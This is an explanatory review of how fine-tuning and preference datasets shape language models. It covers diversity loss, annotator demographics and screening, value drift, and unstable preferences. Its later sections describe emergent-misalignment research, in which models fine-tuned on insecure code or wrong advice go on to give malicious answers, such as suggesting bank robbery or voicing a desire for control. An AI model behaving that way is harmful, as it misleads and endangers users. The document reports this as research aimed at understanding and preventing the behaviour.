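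The answers often stayed varied in wording while converging in meaning. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on a set of prompts that included contested moral and political questions, though the measure doesn't identify which views disappeared. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of instruction following. A model used as a judge chose the trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

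If imitation copies the variety in its data, fine-tuning should narrow a model's output only when the data are less varied than that output. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by fine-tuning on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote a narrower range of stories. When the researchers fine-tuned on Tülu 3's data, using more examples reduced the variety of the output. This fits Skobelev and colleagues' result, because the extra examples brought the model closer to a dataset that was less varied than its pretraining text.

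Researchers can sometimes trace a plot that a model repeats to particular training examples. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data.

### Training changes that preserve variety

Springer and colleagues developed a method to separate what an answer is about from how well the model writes it. During pretraining, they add machine-written tags for features such as topic and location before each passage. In fine-tuning, each answer also has tags, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a good answer for given tags without learning which tags are common in the demonstrations. To respond to a user, the model generates tags, then an answer that fits them.

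For a 2.5-billion-parameter model writing stories, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the entropy of features such as characters and settings from 8.56 to 6.88. With the tags, entropy was 8.30, avoiding about 85% of that loss. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests were nearly the same for both methods. However, most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers used a base model pretrained without tags, so developers cannot simply add the method to an existing model.

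Versions of Olmo 3 that skipped both demonstrations and preference data, going straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, also kept most of the base model's variety (93% on average). But they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing the training answers from more sources, though they did not test the effect of changing only the number of sources. For human demonstrations, Skobelev and colleagues' results suggest collecting several people's answers to the same prompt, at least where opinions differ.

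Much of the variety may survive training without appearing in ordinary answers. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a prompt that asks for five answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot restore variety just by making changes after training, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning.

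## Whose preferences the datasets contain

A preference that most annotators share is a problem only if users don't share it. The gap between annotators' and users' preferences, the term b in the earlier error formula, depends on whom developers hire, what instructions they give, and which answers they let annotators choose between.

### The people behind six datasets

Human datasets differ widely in who made them. Contractors wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected preference data from people who chatted with a model and repeatedly picked the more helpful of two answers. They picked the more harmful answer in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Employees of the software company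 Databricks wrote the 15,000 demonstrations in Dolly, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023).

Researchers designed two later datasets to include more kinds of people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had participants talk to 21 models and rate the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons.

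| Dataset | People | Recruitment | Guidance on what makes a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | Detailed instructions |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | US workers, about 20 of whom produced some 80% of the data | Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, with checks on writing | Mostly their own judgement |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers, writing in 35 languages | Open-source software community | Written guidelines |
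| Dolly | Thousands of employees | Databricks' own staff, in 40 countries | Seven task types taken from InstructGPT |
| PRISM | 1,500 people, from 75 countries of birth | Prolific, a site for research participants | None |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | Their own preference |

Half of the InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey were men, and 44% were women. At OpenAssistant, 89.1% of respondents were men, and the median age was 26. Databricks' chief executive told Tech Brew that his employees were mostly male and included very few doctors or musicians. Kirk and colleagues balanced their national samples by gender where they could.

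The survey figures are rough because only 19 people, under half of the team, answered OpenAI's survey, and only 270, about 2% of the volunteers, answered OpenAssistant's. Among OpenAI's respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. OpenAI describes the team as mostly American or Southeast Asian, which fits these figures only if Bangladesh is counted as part of Southeast Asia. About three-quarters of these respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

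A few people can produce most of a dataset even when it has many contributors. A few very active users wrote a large part of OpenAssistant. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that Anthropic paid 324 US workers to provoke harmful answers, and that about 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by asking each participant for six conversations. They collected 8,011, an average of 5.3 per person.

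Other early datasets also came mainly from a few English-speaking populations. The annotators for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American. DeepMind's annotators for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) all lived in the United Kingdom, and 81% were White. PRISM is broader, but its participants still skew White, Western and educated, and they all wrote in English. The United States and United Kingdom samples each had to include at least 300 people, so the two countries supplied at least 40% of the participants.

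Recruitment channels affect whose preferences a dataset contains, even when anyone may join. OpenAssistant contains a lot of Spanish because prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community publicised it. Anthropic tried recruiting Mechanical Turk workers outside the United States but went back to Americans because spot checks suggested that the international workers' data were worse. It did not study the difference systematically, so some of what looked like low quality may have been unfamiliar style.

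### How screening and instructions shape the data

OpenAI screened applicants to label data for InstructGPT on four criteria: how often they agreed with its researchers on which text was sensitive, how often they agreed with them on how to rank answers, how well they answered sensitive prompts, and which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The rough cutoff for both kinds of agreement was 75%.

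Even a small difference in how often applicants agree with a company's researchers can change who gets hired. Suppose half of the applicants agree with the researchers on 80% of questions and the other half on 70%, perhaps because they have different ideas of what is offensive. If the company hires everyone who matches its researchers on at least 75% of 50 test questions, about 81% of the first group pass, compared with 22% of the second, so the first group makes up 79% of the team. With 200 questions, its share rises to about 93%, because a longer test measures agreement more accurately.

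OpenAI's cutoffs were flexible, so its screening may have had a weaker effect. The annotators it later hired without screening, like the original team, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but they mostly judged answers to ordinary requests, on which screened and unscreened annotators might well agree.

Instructions can change which responses an annotator chooses. For the training data, OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could therefore choose a frank answer to a dangerous question in the training data and reject it in the evaluation. OpenAI's researchers also settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, and acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

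Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom, letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected them for writing well and having varied conversations, on the theory that such people would also judge answers well. It did not filter them by agreement, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic did give some guidance, telling annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and discussing hard cases with its regular workers on Slack. It did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing broken web links.

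OpenAssistant's guidelines asked for answers that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and aware of safety. Kilcher and colleagues found that models trained on the data followed these guidelines closely. Volunteers also earned points and leaderboard places based partly on how highly other volunteers ranked their answers. This scoring rewarded both good writing and matching the tastes of the other volunteers, who were probably mostly young and male.

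The Databricks employees who wrote Dolly had more freedom over content, but their task types, such as brainstorming and summarization, came from the InstructGPT paper, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. OpenAI's idea of what people use an assistant for therefore influenced a dataset that OpenAI's annotators did not work on.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and asked them to discuss their values or a controversial topic in some conversations. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants thus disagreed about whether a model should share their values, as well as about which values it should have.

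### Extensions, evidence or authorities

Whether OpenAI's screening was a mistake depends on what annotators are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Annotators can be extensions of the designers, trying to answer as the designers would if they had time to judge every case. The designers may overrule them whenever they disagree. Annotators can also supply evidence, either about facts, such as whether an answer is dangerous, or about what a community believes. It is irrational for designers to ignore good evidence, even if they dislike what it shows. Finally, annotators can have authority, like a small legislature. Their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not the designers think it is correct. Coyne argues that this authority requires a random or representative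 group, and probably also developers who have agreed to accept the group's decisions.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension and Anthropic's data as mainly evidence. His example of authority is "jury learning", a method that predicts how each annotator would judge a text and lets the operator choose which groups are on the jury and in what proportions. This leaves the operator with a good deal of power, since the makeup of the jury can determine the verdict.

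The right way to check the data depends on which of the three roles the annotators have. If they are an extension of the researchers, the right test is whether they agree with the researchers. If their answers are evidence about public opinion, that test is a poor one because it removes the people whose opinions differ. It is worse if the annotators are an authority, because requiring them to agree with the researchers takes away their independence, just as a legislature has none if its members must agree with the government. Agreement among annotators is a sensible test when a question has a right answer, but when the aim is to represent a divided population, high agreement may mean that the sample is too narrow.

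The choice of role also changes the meaning of b. If annotators are extensions of the designers, the relevant gap is between those two groups, and OpenAI's screening should have reduced it. If annotators stand for the users, the same screening may have widened the gap between them and the users. Coyne concludes that complaints about unrepresentative annotators are misplaced under the extension model. The same complaint then applies to the designers, whose own views may be unrepresentative. OpenAI's researchers did not claim that they, their annotators or their customers were the right source of preferences. They also noted that customers had come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the prompts towards the company's own networks.

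Real projects often mix the roles. For instance, Anthropic's Slack discussions made its annotators' judgements less independent as evidence. Coyne warns that a company might claim its model reflects the public's judgement while keeping control of the outcome, and so appear to pass on responsibility for harm. He recommends choosing a role for each part of the task. A developer could use its own policy for legal risks, doctors for medical accuracy, and a representative sample for questions of taste or politics.

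The same distinction applies when models do the ranking. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, designers write principles and a language model applies them to answers. The principles express the designers' views, but the model interprets them using what it learned from its training text. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group from outside the company chooses the principles.

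### Which values appear in the examples

Researchers can also examine the data directly. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built a list of human values from philosophy and social science journals. Five researchers used the list to label 6,501 examples from Anthropic's data by hand. On a trial set of 200 examples, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

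| Value | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over all of Anthropic's data and two other datasets. One contains answers that OpenAI's WebGPT wrote using web searches, and the other contains answers that GPT-4 wrote. In a check of 500 results, the classifier was right 84% of the time. Information and knowledge dominated all three datasets.

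These percentages describe the content of the data more than the annotators' preferences. Obi and colleagues labelled both the chosen and the rejected answers. The two answers in a pair follow the same conversation, so they will often get the same label whichever one the annotator preferred. A request for a recipe counts as information seeking, but many such requests do not mean that annotators value information above justice. To measure that preference, researchers would have to take pairs where one answer shows more concern for justice than the other and count how often annotators chose the answer that shows more.

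InstructGPT's demonstrations gave the model few examples of moral judgement to learn from. OpenAI labelled only about 0.3% of their prompts as asking for one. That would be about 38 of the 12,725, though OpenAI did not label every prompt for every category. With so few examples, one annotator's moral views could strongly influence how the model answers such prompts.

### Comparing models with the public

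Other studies compare the finished model with the public instead of examining the data. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave language models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. The gap between the models' answers and those of US demographic groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and highly educated people. Durmus and colleagues extended the method to international surveys in the same year. By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

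InstructGPT's annotators were also highly educated, but this does not show they caused the lean. OpenAI's instructions or the pretraining text could also have caused it.

A more basic objection is that people rarely ask an assistant to choose from a list of lettered options. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models answered differently when they could write freely than when they had to pick an option, and that small changes in wording also affected the results. A model that picks "strongly agree" in a survey may present both sides in a conversation, which is what most users see.

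Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by letting models write ordinary answers to 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. The survey company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries as the Community Alignment dataset. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose a favourite from four answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different values, and the fourth was the usual answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

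The researchers focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy. An answer at the secular or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and one at the opposite end 0. GPT-4o scored the answers of 21 models on this scale. Its scores were correct for 80% to 91% of the answers that the researchers had written to express particular values.

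People's average scores centred on "balanced" in every country, with a wide spread. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score of any model on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at or above both. This method can overstate the overlap between people and models, because one unusual model can widen the range for all 21. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

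Some of the spread among people is probably noise. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a participant made roughly 14 relevant choices, or seven per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three value-laden answers would have an average score with a standard deviation of

√(1/6) / √7 ≈ 0.15

and could easily look moderately traditional or moderately secular by chance. But random choices would not move the average person away from 0.5, so noise cannot explain why nearly all the models were on the same side of it. The prompts were also everyday ones, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary use than a political quiz would be.

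### Choices that annotators never see

Even a representative team of annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model writes only secular replies, annotators can choose the best of them, but the data won't show whether they would have preferred a reply that draws on faith.

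The reward model's loss depends on the difference between the rewards of the two answers in a pair. Suppose an answer's reward is w·s plus a score for its other qualities, where s is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one. If both answers are secular, w·s cancels out of the difference, so the comparison provides no information about w.

When the researchers drew four answers to the same prompt from a model, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models. If every answer had the same independent chance q of being traditional, then

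1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.15, so q ≈ 0.04

and only about 8% of pairs would contain exactly one traditional answer. Real prompts vary, so this is only a rough guide. Hiring more religious annotators would do little to help with the other 92%.

PRISM has this weakness despite its varied participants. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models each end of the two dimensions using PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning all worked poorly. They worked much better when a single model was told to represent diverse values and wrote four answers at once. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

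The Community Alignment dataset uses this technique. At least ten annotators judged the same answers for more than 2,500 of its prompts, so developers can see how opinions differ instead of treating one person's choice as everyone's. About 44% of the judgements include a written explanation.

### Answers that are not settled preferences

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot, using whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

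The researchers looked for such instability in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's ratings of them differed by at least 15 points. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, and a similar request in different words 0.

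The errors in PluriHarms did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points if the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

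The verdicts left after filtering may not be better. Strict annotators may look consistent only because their ratings are near the top of the scale, where there is little room to vary. If so, a consistency filter would select people with a particular view while appearing to select for quality, as OpenAI's screening test did. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so developers could not use those traits to screen out unreliable people in advance.

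Rating scales may also exaggerate the problem. Kirk and colleagues note that moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" is demanding and adds noise. Choosing the better of two answers, as annotators do for most preference data, is often easier. Many of the inconsistent ratings in PRISM also concerned trivial content. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion, including all the cases with generic content such as greetings. Inconsistent ratings of greetings are weak evidence about whether people have stable views on religion or free speech.

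Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreement is real. They suggest treating a preference as genuine if it stays the same over time and under different wordings, fits the person's other attitudes and predicts what they do. When people who pass these tests disagree, they differ in values, and averaging their answers would hide the minority's view. But consistency alone doesn't show a difference in values, because annotators may be answering different questions. For example, one may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. In that case, clearer instructions would help more than a larger sample.

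Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' unstable judgements in the same direction, though they have not yet tested this.

Most datasets record each annotator's judgement of an item only once, so they don't show whether that judgement was a settled view or a passing one. If an annotator would prefer answer A on 75% of occasions and answer B on the rest, the dataset records only one choice, say A. Asking the same person again a week later would provide new information, unlike further training passes over the same data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest collecting repeat judgements on a small subset of items, which would cost far less than repeating every judgement.

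## When a dataset's values take hold in training

A model's answers to contested questions can change well before it finishes its first pass over a set of demonstrations. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) questioned models about subjects such as abortion and immigration at intervals during fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Other models wrote nearly all the answers in the training data, so the experiments show how quickly a model adopts a dataset's values, but not how it adopts those of human annotators.

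### Two measures of change

The questions came from PRISM participants' prompts, which GPT-4o rewrote as plain questions. The researchers sorted them by subject, kept 11 topics on which people disagree, and drew 50 questions from each, for a total of 550.

At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Bhatia and colleagues averaged these probabilities over the 250 answers on each topic and treated the three averages as the model's values on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

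Drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers between two checkpoints:

M = v(later) − v(earlier)

If the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude is 0.38. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest level. If that takes 540 of 6,000 steps, the drift time is 0.09.

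### Fine-tuning on WildChat and Alpaca

The researchers fine-tuned four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for three epochs on two datasets. One was the English part of WildChat, with 255,751 training examples and answers from GPT-3.5. The other was Alpaca, with 46,801 training examples. Alpaca's creators started from 175 human-written examples and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write the rest.

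On immigration, Llama-3-3B moved 0.38 towards neutrality when trained on WildChat, with a drift time of 0.09. When trained on Alpaca instead, it moved 0.15 towards support and its neutrality barely changed (0.01). These shifts match the data, since 72.3% of WildChat's examples related to the 11 topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

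However, of 500 "neutral" WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of what the model learned was probably a habit of declining to answer, which is closer to a company's policy than to a view on immigration.

### What early change means for later epochs

The drift time of 0.09 is a fraction of all three epochs, so the model reached its new level about a quarter of the way through the first. If most change comes that early, later epochs may reinforce a model's values more than change them. This is an inference, because Bhatia and colleagues did not compare runs with different numbers of epochs. The shrinking learning rate cannot explain the early change by itself, since the first 9% of steps accounted for only about 15% of the learning rate summed over the run.

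Even early in training, a model may have seen tens of thousands of examples. A quarter of WildChat is roughly 69,000, more than five times the size of InstructGPT's whole demonstration set. The model may have needed far fewer, but the researchers saved their first checkpoint only after about 64,000, so they could not have seen an earlier change. Still, a small human-written dataset might need several passes to have the same effect.

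An average can also stay the same while individual answers become more rigid. Suppose a model gives neutral answers 70% of the time on each of 50 questions. After more training, it is always neutral on 35 of them and always takes a side on the other 15. The average is still 70%, so the drift magnitude is zero, but the model now takes the same stance every time it is asked a given question. Kopiczko and colleagues found that entropy fell with more epochs, which makes this kind of change plausible.

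### Preference optimisation and the value gap

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, again for three epochs. One was Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The other was UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written answers with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They compared three methods: DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model) and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. Its loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

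−log σ((β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | x) − γ)

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win.

The researchers conclude that this stage caused little or no change in values. They attribute this to a small "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs expressed nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style.

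To test this explanation, they built a dataset with a large value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting the value in question and one opposing it. They labeled the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and as rejected throughout the other.

The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed for Llama-3-3B after fine-tuning on WildChat.

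| Topic | Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Synthetic, support preferred | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Synthetic, support preferred | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Climate change action | UltraFeedback | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change action | Synthetic, support preferred | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |

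The value gap made a very large difference for DPO, but it explains the other two methods' results less well. With ordinary data, SimPO shifted by 0.27 on climate change, about 70% as much as neutrality on immigration shifted during fine-tuning and slightly more than SimPO shifted with data designed to teach support. PPO moved more with UltraFeedback on all three topics. UltraFeedback has over six times as many pairs, so the models made more updates. It also made neutral answers less common on these topics with all three methods. Raters who reward helpfulness may have favoured answers over refusals, which would undo some of the neutrality learned from WildChat.

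Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between PPO, SimPO and DPO to their formulas. PPO's penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. SimPO changes the model little further once the preferred answer outscores the other by the set margin. But DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of the other two, which could explain much of its larger effect.

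They also argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already tends to take, and only partly instils ones it rarely takes. The averages over all 11 topics support this for Qwen3-4B, which moved 0.44 towards support when the data favoured support but only 0.23 towards opposition when the data favoured opposition. Llama-3-3B moved 0.42 towards support and 0.49 towards opposition, slightly further in the direction that should have been harder.

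PPO did not always preserve earlier values either. In models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 when the data favoured opposition. However, the published tables list identical figures for a Llama and a Qwen model in this case, so at least one set must be a mistake.

In the synthetic experiment, the models' values also kept changing after the first epoch, which took about 295 updates. The model trained with DPO came close to its peak support for immigration after about 400 updates, during the second epoch. The model trained with SimPO did so only at the end of the third. Repetition can therefore keep changing a model's stance when the dataset is small and the responses in each pair express clearly different values.

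Evidence from a much larger model family supports the importance of fine-tuning. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two versions of each model behaved similarly in tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating on programming tasks. The paper limits its claim to Gemini, and the result doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, which both versions had.

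### A few thousand bad answers

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change a model's behavior on subjects the dataset never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect.

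Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to ordinary advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. A single pass of training on the incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. After training on incorrect car advice, for example, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

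They also mixed good and bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. If the health threshold applied to InstructGPT, ten of its 40 annotators would have had to give bad advice in every demonstration they wrote. A few careless annotators would probably not cause mild misalignment. However, a pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment was already stronger when 5% of the answers were bad.

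The effect is less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly more misaligned in both runs. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12. The questions used to measure misalignment were partly about safety and harm, so the medical data resembled the test much more than the code did.

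### More training on the same bad answers

In the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the effect became detectable. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed no significant difference from its control after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping early. Stopping early worked less well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39% of the task. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that a model is unchanged.

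These results concern the length of a single pass. The most direct figures for repeated passes come from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). With supervised fine-tuning, the average misalignment rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 31.9% after one epoch, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. Nearly all the change came in the first epoch, as expected from Bhatia and colleagues' results. But with another training method in the same study, the rate rose from 34.8% to 42.2%.

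Other experiments give more reason to worry about long training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that models with a lower loss on the harmful training data were usually more misaligned elsewhere, and extra epochs normally lower that loss. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a safeguard that restrains certain internal features during fine-tuning worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued. A safeguard that passes a test after one epoch may therefore fail if a developer later reuses the data.

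Reversing the effect can take very little data. Wang and colleagues continued training a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and its misalignment rate fell to 0.1% after fewer than 150 examples. Training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviours took longer to fade. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

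### Values or style?

The control datasets are good evidence that the models learned more than a style. The correct and incorrect advice covered the same questions in a similar form, but only the incorrect advice caused broad misalignment. Results from insecure code presented as educational suggest that the apparent purpose of an answer matters too.

Style nevertheless affects how far a model generalizes from its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. It fell with both rewrites, so an advice format cannot be the whole explanation, and the rewriting may have weakened the examples. One of their datasets contained only odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Earlier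 research had found that such data could also cause misalignment.

Researchers disagree about what the models learn. Wang and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including villains, and that training on bad answers strengthens the villains because the villains make such answers more likely. They found an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

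Li and colleagues doubt that the model switches to a new character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts in the model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the relationship look tighter than it would for single prompts. Models that had only been told to act evil did not show this pattern. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a villainous character could be stronger on some subjects than on others.

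*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar misalignment rates can differ greatly in which behaviours changed, so a single rate is not enough to tell when a dataset's values have taken hold. In Wang and colleagues' work, too, models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

### Human-written answers

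Models generated most of these datasets, and human-written data gave different results. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written datasets, including insecure code from real projects and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they were also often incoherent. When the researchers excluded models with too many incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The feature linked to villains was not very active either.

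Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found broad misalignment after training Qwen models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. One dataset contained the most upvoted answers and another the most downvoted. Both caused misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. This difference suggests that answer quality mattered, but bad advice cannot easily explain why the most upvoted answers had any effect. Training on text unlike a model's own writing may weaken its earlier safety training, whatever values the text expresses.

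Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite the answers in four human datasets as lightly as possible, and the changes were often barely noticeable. Models trained on the rewritten answers were more coherent and less misaligned than those trained on the originals.

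## Training rounds that return to the same human data

Extra epochs repeat the same prompts and answers. A new training round can also reuse the human answers alongside text the model has written. In self-play fine-tuning, the model learns to prefer the human answers to its own. Other setups add the model's output to the human examples, so the training set grows. Reusing the fixed human data limits how far the model drifts but also ties it to any biases the data contain.

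### How self-play fine-tuning works

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method known as SPIN. At the start of each round, the current model pₜ answers every prompt x in the dataset. Call its answer y′ and the reference answer y. A new copy of the model, p_θ, then trains to minimise the average of

−log σ(λ log [p_θ(y | x)/pₜ(y | x)] − λ log [p_θ(y′ | x)/pₜ(y′ | x)])

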